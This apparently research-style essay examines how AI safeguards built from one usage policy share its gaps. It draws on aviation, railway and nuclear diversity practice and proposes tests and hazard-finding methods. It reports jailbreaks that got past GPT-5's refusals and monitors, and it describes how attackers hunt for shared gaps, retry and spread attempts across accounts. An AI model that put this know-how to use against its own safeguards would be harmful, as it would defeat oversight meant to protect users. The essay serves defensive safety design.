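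Berlin and Swanda gave six models the same definition, first as a short paragraph and then as a detailed document with rulings on borderline cases (the harassment document is more than 300 lines long). GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 disagreed about the presence of harassment in 47 per 1,000 conversations when given the paragraph, but in only 1.5 per 1,000 when given the detailed document.

As with the detailed specifications in the software experiments, an error in such a document would be more likely to reach every model. But Berlin and Swanda counted disagreements between models, and two models that both pass velmarin count as agreeing. Their figures therefore can't show how often all the models missed the same harmful case.

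Li and colleagues changed the content of a policy by deleting the rule that each example broke, but they looked at one classifier at a time. Sharma and colleagues trained their classifiers with and without data generated from the list of permitted content, and including that data improved robustness by more than 40%. Their comparison changed the training data as well as the specification, and it did not measure how often classifiers missed the same cases. As of December 2026, no published study appears to have changed only the specification behind two safeguards and counted what both of them missed.

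### An experiment with one policy or two

In the basic version of the experiment, one team would write policy A and another would write policy B, covering the same hazards without seeing each other's work. The researchers would then train classifiers from one base model, with the same number of examples and the same false alarm rate for each. They would test three pairs: two classifiers trained separately from policy A, two from policy B, and one from each. Experts who had read neither policy would label the test cases.

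The labels must stay the same for every pair, even when a policy omits the harm in question. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026) scores its tests this way, varying how much of the policy a safeguard receives but still counting rules the safeguard never saw.

A fourth pair would serve as a control, with one classifier following policy A and the other following a reworded version of A with the same rules. Rewording alone can change some verdicts, so the benefit of a second policy is how much the pair using policies A and B improves on this control.

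The results need some care, because a simple average will always seem to favor two policies. Let θ_A(x) and θ_B(x) be the chances that classifiers trained from the two policies miss case x. Then

Let θ_A and θ_B be the probabilities that safeguards built by methods A and B miss a given case, and let E be the average over cases. If any two safeguards miss a given case independently, then (joint miss rate of A with A + joint miss rate of B with B) / 2 − joint miss rate of A with B = ½E[(θ_A − θ_B)²]. The joint miss rate of a mixed pair is therefore never higher than the average for same-method pairs, and it is lower whenever the two methods differ in how likely they are to miss some cases.

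The right-hand side can't be negative, so apart from sampling error, the mixed pair does at least as well as the average of the two single-policy pairs, even if policy B is poor. The useful comparison is with the better single-policy pair. If B omitted velmarin and also two other compounds that A included, a developer could be better off using A twice.

In the earlier example, where the two policies had equally large gaps in different places, joint misses fell from 26.5 to 9.7 per 1,000. About 1,000 harmful cases would probably be enough to detect a difference that large, but detecting a smaller one would take more.

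Researchers could also start with an easier version that uses one complete policy and creates gaps in it deliberately. *ProGuard* (2025) randomly removes half the categories from a list of harms to test whether a safeguard detects cases that no longer fit. Researchers could give one pair of classifiers the same shortened list and give each classifier in a second pair its own independently shortened list. Half the categories would then be missing from both lists in the first pair, but only about a quarter would be missing from both in the second. If the joint misses differed much less than that between the pairs, the classifiers would be catching many of the removed harms from general knowledge.

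The cheaper version would measure how fully safeguards inherit an omission. It could not show whether two teams of real authors tend to overlook the same harms, because random deletion makes the gaps independent. Testing that would require policies from several pairs of teams, since any one pair might agree or differ by chance. Writing those policies would probably cost more than training the classifiers.

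## Finding gaps that tests written from the policy cannot show

When a developer labels its test cases from its usage policy, the tests cannot reveal harmful requests that the policy fails to prohibit, because letting those requests through counts as correct. To find these gaps, the developer needs another source for the correct answers to its test cases, such as accident reports or chemists who have never read the policy. Even then, it can only estimate how many gaps remain.

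### The oracle problem

William Howden introduced the term "oracle" to software testing in 1978. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, by Barr, Harman and colleagues, defines a test oracle as a procedure that distinguishes correct behavior from incorrect behavior. It defines the ground truth as an imaginary oracle that always gives the right answer, which nobody can know except in trivial cases. A real oracle is unsound if it accepts something wrong and incomplete if it rejects something right. A usage policy used as an oracle is therefore unsound wherever it has a gap and incomplete wherever it forbids something harmless.

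Suppose the household chemistry company writes its tests from its list of forty substances. The testers will probably never think of velmarin. If a velmarin question gets in by chance, they will mark a helpful answer as correct and count a refusal as an error, even though refusing is the better judgment. If the test has 980 harmless requests and 20 velmarin requests, all marked harmless, a model that refused only those 20 because of the fumes would have a false alarm rate of 2%, and the company might even train it to stop refusing them.

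OpenAI judged many of its tests of GPT-5 against its own policies, using grading models to check whether answers were unsafe "according to relevant OpenAI policy". The main reasoning model scored between 0.995 and 0.999 on four groups of requests combined with known jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around refusals. These scores are good evidence that the model follows the policy, but they don't measure whether the policy is complete. People with relevant PhDs supplied some of the biological test prompts, but they were trying to obtain information that OpenAI had trained the model not to give, rather than checking what the taxonomy covered.

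Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, points out that the scoring rule determines which outputs count as harmful, so changing the rule changes the measured harm rate even if the model stays the same. If the rule accepts every answer about velmarin, the measured harm rate for velmarin is zero however many prompts the testers try, so a larger test would not reveal the gap.

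The software experiments had the same limit, since their oracles followed the same specification as the versions. Knight and Leveson had good reason to trust their oracle, which had been through several million test cases and a structured review, but they conceded that they would not detect a fault common to it and all 27 versions. They argued correctly that such a fault would only strengthen their case against independence, but it would also mean that every version was less reliable than they had measured. Ron and colleagues likewise describe their results as faults relative to a fixed specification and oracle.

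### What a test without gap cases reports

Take the earlier velmarin gap, which holds 2% of harmful requests, and let each of three layers independently miss 10% of the rest. If all the test cases come from the policy, none of them lies in the gap, and the test reports a joint miss rate of 0.1³, or 0.1%. The true rate is

0.02 + 0.98 × 0.1³ = 0.02098,

or about 2.1%.

| Number of layers | Joint miss rate reported by the test | True joint miss rate |
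|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 11.8% |
| 2 | 1% | 2.98% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 2.10% |
| 4 | 0.01% | 2.01% |

Adding a fourth layer built from the same policy cuts joint misses by about 4%, though the test shows a 90% cut. Closing half of the gap would reduce joint misses far more, bringing the true rate for three layers down to 1.1%.

A random sample of 149 requests from all those that are actually harmful would have a 95% chance of including at least one from this gap. An expert who labeled the sample without using the policy could then notice the gap. But nobody has a complete collection of harmful requests to sample from, and smaller gaps would take far larger samples. For a gap that covers one harmful request in 10,000, the same chance would take about 30,000 requests.

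Looking where gaps are likely is more efficient. Kaur gives an illustrative calculation for a test that draws harmful output from an unsafe model 90% of the time and from an acceptable one 10% of the time. If the harm turns up once in 1,000 prompts, one clean result from this test provides as much evidence as about 4,400 clean results from ordinary prompts. The calculation assumes that the testers recognize the harm when they see it, so they still need an oracle other than the policy.

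### Other sources of right answers

None of the alternatives to the policy is always right. *The Oracle Problem and the Teaching of Software Testing* describes oracles in general as useful tools that sometimes lead testers to the wrong decision. A developer needs a source whose mistakes differ from its policy's.

Incident reports are the most direct way to find gaps, because they can reveal a harm that nobody had imagined. In 2025, OpenAI withdrew a version of GPT-4o that had become sycophantic, flattering users and agreeing with them too readily. For GPT-5, the company measured sycophancy and trained against it. It also began asking clinicians and other researchers for feedback on its definitions of worrying interactions, such as those involving emotional dependency. Sycophancy is a fault in the model rather than a forbidden use, but incidents can reveal policy gaps in the same way.

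Incidents may reveal a gap only after somebody is hurt and connects the injury with the AI system. A person who falls ill after boiling down velmarin may blame the cleaner and never mention the assistant. Incidents also lose some of their value as an independent check once a developer trains on them. OpenAI used a sycophancy score as a training reward. If a later test defines sycophancy the same way, the model and the test will share any mistake in the definition.

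Hazard analysis can find some gaps before anyone is hurt. One method, systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA), starts from the losses that people want to avoid and works back to how the system could cause them. Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, describes four stages:

1. List the losses, and the hazards that could lead to them.
2. Draw the control structure, which shows who or what gives instructions to which part of the system and what feedback comes back.
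3. For each instruction, ask whether it could be dangerous if it is missing, if it is given, if it comes at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or if it lasts too long or too short a time.
4. Work out why each of these might happen.

For the household assistant, one loss is that a user is poisoned. The hazard is that someone heats a product without knowing that it gives off poisonous fumes, and the missing instruction is a warning from the assistant. When the analysts ask why the warning might be missing, one answer is that the product went on sale after the company wrote its list and nobody has the job of checking new products. The analysts could find this gap without having heard of velmarin. They could find it even if every layer worked as designed, because in STPA an accident need not begin with a broken part.

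Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) found a similar weakness in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, where they applied STPA and two related methods to an imaginary AI company whose staff use AI agents to write code. They based the company on AI companies' published documents, which describe four mechanisms that enforce rules on the agents, including access controls and restricted environments for running code, but do not identify who writes the rules. Carlucci and colleagues observe that each mechanism is "only as tight as its policy content", and that without an owner for the rules, nobody gets feedback on how they drift. Real companies may have such owners without saying so publicly.

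STPA won't find a loss that nobody lists at the start. It also depends on judgment, and Carlucci and colleagues expect different analysts to identify different hazards from the same sources. A developer could benefit from this by commissioning two analyses, provided they are independent. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) presents a tool in which ordinary software lists every instruction to examine, a language model fills in the dangers, and an engineer makes the judgments. The tool offers starter packs of common losses and hazards for fields such as medicine and aviation. Two teams that began with the same pack could both miss any loss or hazard it leaves out.

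A structured search for hazards need not take much work. Mylius cites a trial at Google in which two engineers, working part-time for five months, found defects whose repair would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. But when Mylius reviewed AI companies' safety frameworks in 2025, he found mentions of workshops and expert forecasts but no description of a structured method for finding hazards.

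Domain experts who have not read the policy can supply knowledge that its writers lacked. A chemist who works on household poisonings might know about velmarin's fumes or guess at them from its ingredients. But experts tend to miss hazards outside their field, and they may have learned from the same reference books as the policy's writers. They will also object to things that the developer permits on purpose, so somebody has to decide which objections point to real gaps.

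The easiest way to look for gaps in a usage policy is to compare it with other developers' policies. If one company forbids something that another company's policy does not mention, the second policy may have a gap. This comparison will not find harms that the whole industry has overlooked, and it is less useful if companies borrow from one another's policies.

Developers can use laws and official lists of restricted substances to find where their policy falls short of rules that already apply to them. However, these laws and lists often lag behind new products, and many harmful things are legal, such as Velmarin, which is sold in shops. A law may also name a harm without defining it well enough to label examples. According to Carlucci and colleagues, California's SB 53, a law on advanced AI, and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI both treat loss of control as a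 risk, but neither defines it fully enough to guide consistent oversight.

### Testers with and without the policy

Outside testers can also act as an oracle, but what they find depends on what the developer has shown them. For GPT-5, the UK AI Security Institute had OpenAI's biological content policy, the design of the monitor, and the monitor's written reasoning. The institute found several jailbreaks that got past the model's refusals. One got past every layer, and the monitor flagged the content produced by the others. Inside knowledge probably made this search faster, and a tester who has the policy can also criticize its wording. But a tester trying to obtain forbidden content will tend to count a jailbreak as successful only if it produces something the policy lists as forbidden.

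Testers who have not seen the policy have to decide for themselves what would be harmful, so they are more likely to ask about something the policy omits. They will also waste time on requests that the developer permits for good reasons. To avoid this waste and still learn what the policy omits, a developer can ask the testers to list the hazards they would look for, keep a dated copy of the list, and then show them the policy. The list has to come first because testers can't forget the policy once they have read it.

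The developer can still lose the benefit when it scores the results. In another test of GPT-5, people on the Gray Swan platform made 28,367 attempts to obtain answers that met ten rubrics on biological weapons, and 277 succeeded. OpenAI reviewed 60 examples and concluded that its monitor would have blocked 58. It attributed the other two to errors in its own grading rubrics, which had counted them as harmful. That may well be correct, but when a finding calls the definition of harm into question, someone who didn't write that definition should judge the finding. Otherwise a tester could report the velmarin problem and the company could dismiss it because velmarin isn't on the list.

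### Searching for disagreements

A developer can also look for gaps without knowing the right answers in advance. It can compare its layers with one another, as the software researchers compared their programs, and examine every disagreement. In *Can LLMs help find Ambiguities in Protocol Specifications?*, Dang, Tan and colleagues (2026) used such comparisons on the specifications for 5G mobile networks. These specifications define the format of each message formally but explain in ordinary prose how equipment should respond to it.

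The researchers first used a language model to read the specification one procedure at a time and answer narrow questions, such as whether it defines what should happen when a given message arrives in a given state. A separate program compared the responses that the specification allowed and generated tests. The researchers then ran the tests on two independently written 5G systems, OpenAirInterface and srsRAN.

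The two systems behaved differently in 60 cases, and in 32 of them they took conflicting actions, such as one accepting a message that the other rejected. In one case, the network sends a base station a command listing some of a phone's data sessions to end, including one that is no longer active. OpenAirInterface skips that entry and ends the others, while srsRAN rejects the command and disconnects the phone. The specification has no rule for this case. The language model had found such gaps by reading, and the comparison confirmed that they had practical effects. Code review or agreement between two experts supported 185 of the 197 gaps that one of the models proposed.

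An AI developer could run all its layers on many unlabeled requests and have people review the ones on which the layers disagree. The stress test of OpenAI's Model Spec did something similar with twelve models. If the household assistant's model refuses a velmarin request because of its general knowledge but the classifiers allow it, reviewers can find the gap in the policy by examining that disagreement.

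The method fails when every system does the same thing. Dang and colleagues set aside openings where all the permitted readings lead to the same outcome. They also could not say what share of all openings they had found, because nobody has a complete list.

This blind spot is probably more serious for usage policies than for network specifications. When a specification has no rule for a message, each engineering team has to invent a response, and their responses may well differ. But a usage policy allows whatever it doesn't forbid, so layers that follow it closely will all let velmarin through, and comparing them will show nothing unusual.

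Asking a language model to read the policy and list what is missing does not require disagreement, but it produces many false leads. When Dang and colleagues gave whole specifications to GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 without the narrow questions, only 46% of the 530 findings were genuine. In another 35%, the models mistook a freedom that the specification grants on purpose for an oversight. Usage policies leave most subjects open on purpose, so models seem likely to make the same mistake with them. A developer might do better to take each loss from a hazard analysis and ask which permitted kinds of help could contribute to it.

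### Estimating what nobody has found

Biologists estimate the size of an animal population by catching some animals, marking them, letting them go, and seeing how many marked ones turn up in a second catch. A developer can apply this method, called capture-recapture, to hazards. Suppose two people independently list dangers for the household assistant. The first finds 40, the second finds 30, and 20 are on both lists. The second person found 20 of the first person's 40, or half. If that person finds half of all hazards, the 30 on the second list are half of the total, which must be 60. In general,

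estimated total = (first list × second list) / overlap = (40 × 30) / 20 = 60.

Together the two people found 40 + 30 − 20 = 50 different hazards, so about ten remain. This estimate is rough because, with lists this short, chance alone could put the total anywhere from about 50 to 70.

The estimate assumes that a hazard one person has found is no more likely than any other to be on the second person's list. This assumption fails when the two people think alike. Suppose there are 100 hazards, of which 60 appear in standard reference books and 40 do not, and both people rely on the books. The first finds two-thirds of the 60 and the second finds half, independently of each other. Their lists will again have about 40 and 30 entries, with 20 in common, and the estimate will again be 60. But 50 hazards remain unfound, rather than the ten the estimate implies, and no calculation from the two lists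 could reveal the 40 that are missing from the books.

A milder similarity has a milder effect. If a and b are the chances that the first and second person find a given hazard, the expected overlap is

total × (E[a] × E[b] + Cov(a, b)).

This has the same form as Littlewood and Miller's formula for two programs that fail together. When both people tend to find the same obvious hazards, the covariance is positive, so the overlap is larger than independence would produce and the estimated total is too small. If they divide the work, with one covering fumes and the other burns, the overlap shrinks and the estimate becomes too large.

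Sharing notes also inflates the overlap between testers' lists. In one of OpenAI's campaigns, 19 biologists spent about 380 hours looking for jailbreaks in GPT-5 and reported 46 possible ones. They discussed their work in a shared chat channel and built on each other's findings. This is a sensible way to find jailbreaks, but a capture-recapture estimate needs lists from people who worked separately.

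The developer must also decide when two entries describe the same hazard. Dang and colleagues ran their search with three language models and compared the results. Under strict matching, 5% of the openings found by any model appeared in all three models' results, and 28% appeared in at least two. Under looser matching, the figures were 17% and 54%. If the models were equally good and worked independently, the shares found by at least two would mean that together they had found about 60% of all openings under strict matching and 86% under looser matching. Changing only the matching rule therefore lowers the estimated share still unfound from 40% to 14%.

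Similar thinking is the more likely problem for hazard lists, so the estimate is best treated as a minimum. A high estimate is a good reason to keep looking, but a low one is only weak evidence that the search is nearly complete. The estimate also counts hazards rather than requests. Ten unfound hazards could account for one harmful request in a million or one in fifty, so the estimate cannot be used to correct a measured joint miss rate.

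## Choosing between a better policy and a second specification

When a developer finds a gap in its usage policy, it can correct the policy and update every layer built from it. Deciding whether one document should keep defining harm for all the layers is harder. The money for a second specification could instead be spent improving the first. Engineers in aviation, railways and nuclear power have faced much the same choice since the 1970s.

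### From one policy to a different function

The table lists six options, from the least separate to the most.

| Option | Errors it can catch | Errors it is likely to leave |
|---|---|---|
| Improve the one policy | Ambiguous wording, and outdated rules if somebody has the job of checking them | Omissions and misplaced lines that the reviewers don't notice either |
| Write two policies, compare them, and merge them before building | Omissions and misplaced lines on which the drafts differ | Errors common to both drafts, which then reach every layer |
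| Keep one policy in two notations | Ambiguity and missing cases that the stricter notation exposes | The author's own mistakes about what is harmful |
| Keep two policies by separate authors | The same as merging, plus differences that a comparison would overlook | Harms that neither author knew about |
| Draw the second policy from a different source of hazards | Omissions that come from shared reference books or a shared threat model | Harms missing from both sources |
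| Protect by a different function | Any kind of policy error, if the function doesn't rely on the policy's definition of harm | Harms that the function can't detect |

For the household chemistry assistant, a second notation might be a table with a verdict for every combination of substance, concentration and use, but an author who had never heard of velmarin would leave it out of the table too. A different source of hazards might be a poison center's records, where velmarin could appear before any reference book mentioned it. A different function might be a check that blocks advice to heat any cleaning product unless the manufacturer's instructions allow it. Because that rule is about heating, it covers products nobody has listed.

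Merging two policies can work better than keeping both. In this example, the assistant has two layers and there are two policies, each of which fails to cover 20 of every 1,000 harmful requests. As before, each layer misses about 8.2% of the requests that its policy covers. The table gives the number of harmful requests per 1,000 that get past both layers.

| | Gaps don't overlap | Half of each gap overlaps |
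|---|---|---|
| Both layers follow the first policy | 26.5 | 26.5 |
| Both follow the first policy, after more work halves its gap | 16.6 | 16.6 |
| Each layer follows its own policy | 9.7 | 18.1 |
| Both follow a merged policy | 6.7 | 16.6 |

Merging does better because both layers then cover everything that either author thought of. But the result in the last row holds only if the people comparing the drafts find every difference and keep the right rule each time. If they would overlook a given gap more than about 7.5% of the time, keeping the policies separate is better. If the money for a second policy could instead halve the gap in the first, keeping two policies is the better purchase only when they share less than about 41% of their gaps.

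Merging also lets the authors discuss a mistaken ban and drop it, whereas a harmless request has to satisfy both policies if they are kept separate. But developers revise their policies often, and a bad edit to a merged policy reaches every layer at once. A developer could also compare two policies, repair each one, and keep them separate. This gives the lowest figures as long as the policies stay different, but every repair makes them more alike, and authors who have read each other's work will find it harder to think of something new.

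### The case for one good document

Nancy Leveson, who ran the 1986 experiment with John Knight, has argued that most accidents involving software come from errors in its requirements, where the program does what its specification calls for and the specified behavior is dangerous. The Seattle Times' *Computer With Wings* (1995) gives the example of a Swedish Gripen fighter that crashed at an air show in 1993. Its programmers had not anticipated large, rapid movements of the control stick, which the software amplified. If errors in requirements cause most of the harm, a developer should spend its money on getting the requirements right.

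Accident figures support this view. The Health and Safety Executive, the UK's workplace safety regulator, reviewed 34 incidents involving control systems. It traced 44% of them mainly to the specification, 15% to design and implementation, and about a fifth to changes made after the system entered service. The sample is small, but it covers real failures in several industries. *Requirements Defects over a Project Lifetime* covers a single car project at Bosch, where engineers reported 588 requirements defects over four and a half years. In 61% of them, a requirement was incorrect or incomplete. These defects correspond to misplaced lines and omissions in a usage policy, which clearer wording alone would not remove.

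PBL (2008), an engineer on a pilots' forum, argues against N-version programming in *BA038 (B777) Thread*. PBL cites NASA research that attributed well over 95% of failures in some aerospace systems to a mismatch between the requirements and the conditions the systems met. If 19 out of 20 failures come from the requirements, writing the program several times can prevent at most one in 20.

Knight and Leveson point out that almost none of the experiments on N-version programming had compared it with other ways of spending the same money, such as more thorough testing or mathematical proof that a program is correct. Nobody seems to have made this comparison for usage policies either, by giving one team twice the budget and comparing its policy with the combined work of two teams on the normal budget.

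### Why Boeing gave up on separate programs

The best-known example of a company that planned separate versions and then abandoned them is Boeing, with its 777 airliner. The airplane's three flight computers calculate how the control surfaces on the wings and tail should move, and each contains three processors of different makes. Keith Hill, who was Boeing's chief engineer for the airplane's embedded software, writes in *Comments on aspects of Mary Schiavo's book "Flying Blind, Flying Safe"* (1997) that Boeing originally planned to use source code in three languages. The company settled on a single program in Ada, which it translated for each of the three processors.

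Accounts differ on why Boeing made the change. An unnamed source told The Seattle Times that three teams at the supplier, GEC-Avionics, kept asking for clarification of Boeing's specification, which slowed the work until Boeing chose to have one team write a single program. Hill accuses the newspaper of bias against Boeing. He says the company decided after long study that one language was better, and that the change raised its costs in the short term. The added cost counts against the idea that Boeing was simply saving money.

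The Boeing engineer Y. C. Yeh gave technical reasons. Ashmore, Hadley and Sharp (2023), in *Reducing the Risk of a Software Common Mode Failure*, report Yeh's account of the 7J7, an earlier Boeing project that led to the 777's flight controls. The separate teams had to ask so many questions about the requirements that they irreparably compromised their independence. (Ashmore and colleagues also state that different teams wrote the software for the 777's three processors, but Hill's account and the newspaper's both contradict this.)

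Suppose a specification is unclear about how fast a rudder may move, and one team asks the engineers about it. If the engineers send the answer to every team, all the teams will use the same reading, including any mistake in it. If they answer only the team that asked, the programs may do different jobs. After a few hundred questions, either the teams have learned to think like the people who wrote the specification, or their programs differ in ways that make the outputs hard to compare.

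In a later paper, *Design considerations in Boeing 777 fly-by-wire computers* (1998), Yeh writes that the most common source of error in Boeing's experience was a basic requirement that was wrong or misread. Bernd, another forum contributor, quotes the passage. Close contact between programmers and the engineers who write requirements reduces misreading, and it lets programmers warn the engineers about problems while the requirements are still taking shape. Separate teams must give up that contact to stay independent.

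The Seattle Times reports that the 777's flight computers shut down all rudder control on several early test flights. They were programmed to do this if the rudder's position differed too much from what they had commanded. Nobody had allowed for how far the tail flexed when the rudder moved, and the feedback signal was off by about two degrees. If the limit came from a shared requirement, three separately written programs would all have shut down the rudder. Someone who knew how the tail behaved could have caught the mistake by reading one line of the specification.

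Boeing's experience is a good reason for the people who train classifiers to talk to the people who write the policy. Every question from a labeler shows where the policy is unclear, so a developer that restricts these questions to keep its layers independent would lose an easy way to improve the policy.

But the argument is weaker against a second specification than against a second program. Boeing would have had several teams working from one set of requirements. With two policies, each group of classifier builders could stay in close contact with its own policy's authors. PBL's arithmetic also changes, because separate requirements are aimed at the 19 failures that separate programs can't prevent, though it is unknown how many they would prevent. The two groups of policy authors would still share a source that is hard to remove, because both would have to ask the same executives what the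 company wants to permit.

### Different functions in aircraft and railways

Aviation guidance distinguishes separate requirements from separate development. ARP4754A, SAE International's 2010 guide to developing aircraft systems (since revised), calls them functional independence and item development independence. Functional independence means that the functions differ, so a shared error in their requirements is less likely. Item development independence means that the hardware or software was developed separately, so a shared development error is less likely. Wheel brakes and thrust reversers both slow an aircraft on the runway, but they work in different ways and have different requirements. Two brake controllers that separate teams build from one specification are independent only in their development.

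The distinction affects how much work a manufacturer has to do. If two items are independent only in their development, the guide may allow less rigorous work on each item, but not on the requirements they share. DO-178C, the corresponding standard for aircraft software, likewise treats any work completed before versions of a program diverge as a possible source of common errors, as Ashmore and colleagues note. It also acknowledges that engineers usually can't measure how dissimilar two programs are, so manufacturers use dissimilarity as a precaution on top of the normal work. By these definitions, OpenAI's separate training of its model and its classifiers provides independence in development, but perhaps not functional independence.

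Diversity helps only against faults that the systems don't share. The Airbus A320 has two types of flight computer, with different processors and manufacturers. Ashmore and colleagues describe a flight on which the air conditioning failed and both computers of one type stopped working, because a batch of them contained a component that could not tolerate the heat. The computers of the other type took over because their hardware was different, but that difference would not have corrected a mistaken requirement that both types followed.

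Boeing gave up on writing the 777's flight control function three times, so the flight computers all run one program, but it kept a simpler function as a backup. *Boeing B-777* (Bartley, 2001) describes this backup, called direct mode, in which the electronics that move the control surfaces stop processing commands from the flight computers. A pilot who suspects a fault in the computers can switch them off, and the cockpit controls then send their signals straight to those electronics. Direct mode leaves out the elaborate calculations of normal flight, so it has fewer requirements to get wrong.

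The Austrian railway interlocking system ELEKTRA comes closest to a second policy. An interlocking sets the switches and signals in a station and prevents trains from being given conflicting routes. In ELEKTRA, one channel works out how to carry out the operator's commands. A safety channel, written separately in a language for logical rules, checks each proposed action against the railway's safety rules. It doesn't need to work out the best route for a train, and might just keep a signal from turning green if another train occupies the track ahead. An action goes forward only if it passes this check, so a mistake in the requirements for the control logic becomes dangerous only if the safety rules also fail to catch it.

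Bishop gives railway interlocking as a case where several versions of one program make sense, because its requirements are well established and there is no real option of using a different function for protection. ELEKTRA suggests that such an option exists, and Bishop's broader argument also favors it. He warns that relying too heavily on software diversity can produce programs that follow the wrong specification very closely, and he suggests putting the diversity at a higher level, in the functions that protect the system.

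ELEKTRA was built for railways, which have spent more than a century learning which situations cause collisions, and a fairly short list of rules covers most of them. AI developers lack that advantage. A safety channel for an AI system would need rules that are just as simple and don't depend on the full usage policy, such as the check on heating cleaning products. That check would also block some harmless advice, like boiling vinegar in a kettle to remove limescale, unless it included an exception. ELEKTRA's two channels could still fail together if both relied on the same faulty station plan.

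### Measuring different things in a reactor

Nuclear engineers often have a second way to detect an accident. If a pipe breaks in a pressurized-water reactor, pressure falls in the cooling system and rises in the surrounding building. Engineers can set one system to shut the reactor down when pressure in the cooling system falls below a limit, and another to act when pressure in the building rises above a limit. If they set one limit wrongly, the other can still work because they calculated it from a different effect of the break.

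Preckshot's *Method for Performing Diversity and Defense-in-Depth Analyses of Reactor Protection Systems* (NUREG/CR-6303), a report for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, distinguishes six kinds of diversity: human, design, software, functional, signal and equipment. Two systems have signal diversity if they measure different quantities, either of which can reveal the problem. They have functional diversity if they do physically different things that both help to prevent the accident. Separate programming teams would count as human diversity, so an engineer using these categories would not accept a second team as a substitute for measuring a second quantity.

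A later report, *Diversity Strategies for Nuclear Power Plant Instrumentation and Control Systems* (NUREG/CR-7007; Wood, Belles and colleagues, 2010), puts more weight on technology. It groups strategies by how different the equipment is, from analog paired with digital down to two digital designs with different architectures. It combines this with other kinds of diversity, including differences in signals and functions. Different equipment protects against faults in chips and operating systems. An AI developer that copied only the equipment diversity would end up with a probe, a language model and a text filter that all used the same list of forbidden substances.

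Two international standards explain why different inputs help even when some of the software is the same. IEC 60880 covers software for the most important nuclear safety functions, and IEC 62340 covers common-cause failures. NRC staff note that NUREG/CR-7007 refers to guidance from both. In the standards' terms, a hidden software fault does nothing until a particular history of inputs and internal states, called a signal trajectory, triggers it. Two systems that measure different quantities have different trajectories, so an event that triggers a fault in one is less likely to trigger one in the other at the same time. By contrast, an input classifier and a refusal-trained model receive the same request.

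Canada's rules for reactors are stricter about separation than most. The National Academies quote a 1996 draft guide from the Canadian regulator, which requires two independent and diverse shutdown systems. The guide warns that the diversity may be compromised if both systems use software to do similar things, and it recommends countering this with other kinds of diversity, such as functional diversity. In the CANDU reactors that Canada developed, one system drops neutron-absorbing rods into the core and the other injects a neutron-absorbing liquid. Bishop points out that the two systems' computers don't need to vote, since each triggers its own shutdown mechanism.

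None of this guidance gives a number that an AI developer could use. According to the International Atomic Energy Agency, countries have different requirements for backup protection systems and have not agreed on how much diversity is enough. US regulators do warn, in a passage quoted by Ashmore and colleagues, that versions developed from the same software requirements may not fail independently.

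### What could count as a second signal for misuse

The nuclear approach works because the same broken pipe changes several physical quantities, and engineers can calculate from each one when the reactor is in danger. Nobody can calculate when a chemistry answer becomes harmful, so people have to decide. If the same people decide for every signal, their mistakes will affect every signal. A useful second signal for misuse therefore needs its own source of information and its own definition of what should trigger it.

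| Signal | What it can add | How it could still share the policy's gap |
|---|---|---|
| The model's internal activity | Evidence of what the model is about to write, even if the request is disguised | Its training labels come from the same taxonomy |
| Account history | Patterns spread over many conversations, including repeated blocked requests | Reviewers search only for the taxonomy's categories |
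| Tool actions | What an AI agent is about to do, whatever reason the user gave | The developer copies its rules for actions from the policy |
| Purchases | Evidence that somebody is obtaining materials | The seller and the developer use the same official list |

Internal activity is the weakest of the four as a safeguard against policy errors, because a probe trained on the taxonomy's labels reproduces any errors in them.

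Account history contains information that no single message does. A person might ask ten innocent-looking questions on ten different days that together describe how to make a poison. OpenAI's account screening for GPT-5 could look across conversations, but it used the same biological taxonomy as the other layers. A screening rule based on behavior would be more independent, such as one that flags accounts for rephrasing a blocked request many times, whatever the subject. This would do little to help someone who innocently boils velmarin, because that person asks once and gets an answer.

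Limits on tool actions come closest to functional diversity. When an AI agent can run programs, send messages or spend money, a developer can limit what it can do without deciding whether the user's purpose is harmful. An agent with a spending limit of $50 can't place a $5,000 order for chemicals, even if neither the model nor the classifiers recognize what the chemicals are for. The limit has its own requirements, separate from the usage policy, and it works against harms that nobody has named. But it does nothing when the assistant only gives advice and the user acts on it.

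Many companies that make DNA to order already check the requested sequences and the customer, so somebody who got dangerous instructions from an AI system might still fail to get the material. These checks use the companies' own information and don't depend on how the user worded a question to a chatbot, though they may rely on the same official lists of dangerous organisms as the AI developer. The developer usually can't see these purchases, so it can't count on a check unless it knows that the seller carries one out. Such checks also wouldn't stop someone from buying Velmarin, which any shop sells.

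A reactor also has a safe state. Shutting it down by mistake costs money but seldom endangers anyone, so either protection system can be allowed to shut it down alone. Refusing a request is not always safe. Someone who has already boiled velmarin and asks how to clear the fumes from the kitchen needs an answer quickly, and a second safeguard that blocks everything about velmarin fumes could cause the injury it was meant to prevent. As a developer adds safeguards that can each block an answer, it has to check more for cases like this one.

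### Attackers who look for the gap

People who want to misuse an AI system search for gaps that its safeguards share, whereas a reactor's pipes break regardless of which conditions both of its shutdown systems miss. Once one person finds a gap, others can use it too, so the share of ordinary harmful requests that fall in a gap can badly understate the danger.

Suppose both of the household assistant's layers follow the policy that omits velmarin, so that 26.5 of every 1,000 harmful requests get through. Suppose also that 100 of those 1,000 requests come from people who want to make poisonous fumes of any kind, and that these people learn about velmarin. All 100 of their requests then get through, along with about 24 of the other 900, so the total rises from 26.5 to about 124.

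If each layer has its own policy and the gaps don't overlap, no subject gets past both layers automatically. The same 100 people would have to choose a subject that one policy omits and hope the other layer makes a mistake. About 8 would succeed on the first attempt, and the total would be about 17. A second policy therefore helps much more against people who look for gaps than the figures for ordinary requests suggest.

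The advantage shrinks if attackers can keep trying. If each of the 100 makes ten attempts, with an independent 8.2% chance of success each time, more than half would get through. Attackers can also combine weaknesses that would rarely occur together by chance, such as by asking about a subject that one policy omits and disguising the request in a way that fools the other layer. A low correlation between two layers' misses on ordinary requests is therefore weak evidence of how they will perform against such attackers.

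Account history is useful as a second signal because repeated attempts leave a record. A person who needs ten tries to get past a layer has nine blocked requests on file, unless they spread the attempts over several accounts. A request that falls into a gap common to both policies is never blocked, so it leaves no such record and the developer has no reason to review the account.

### Choosing by hazard

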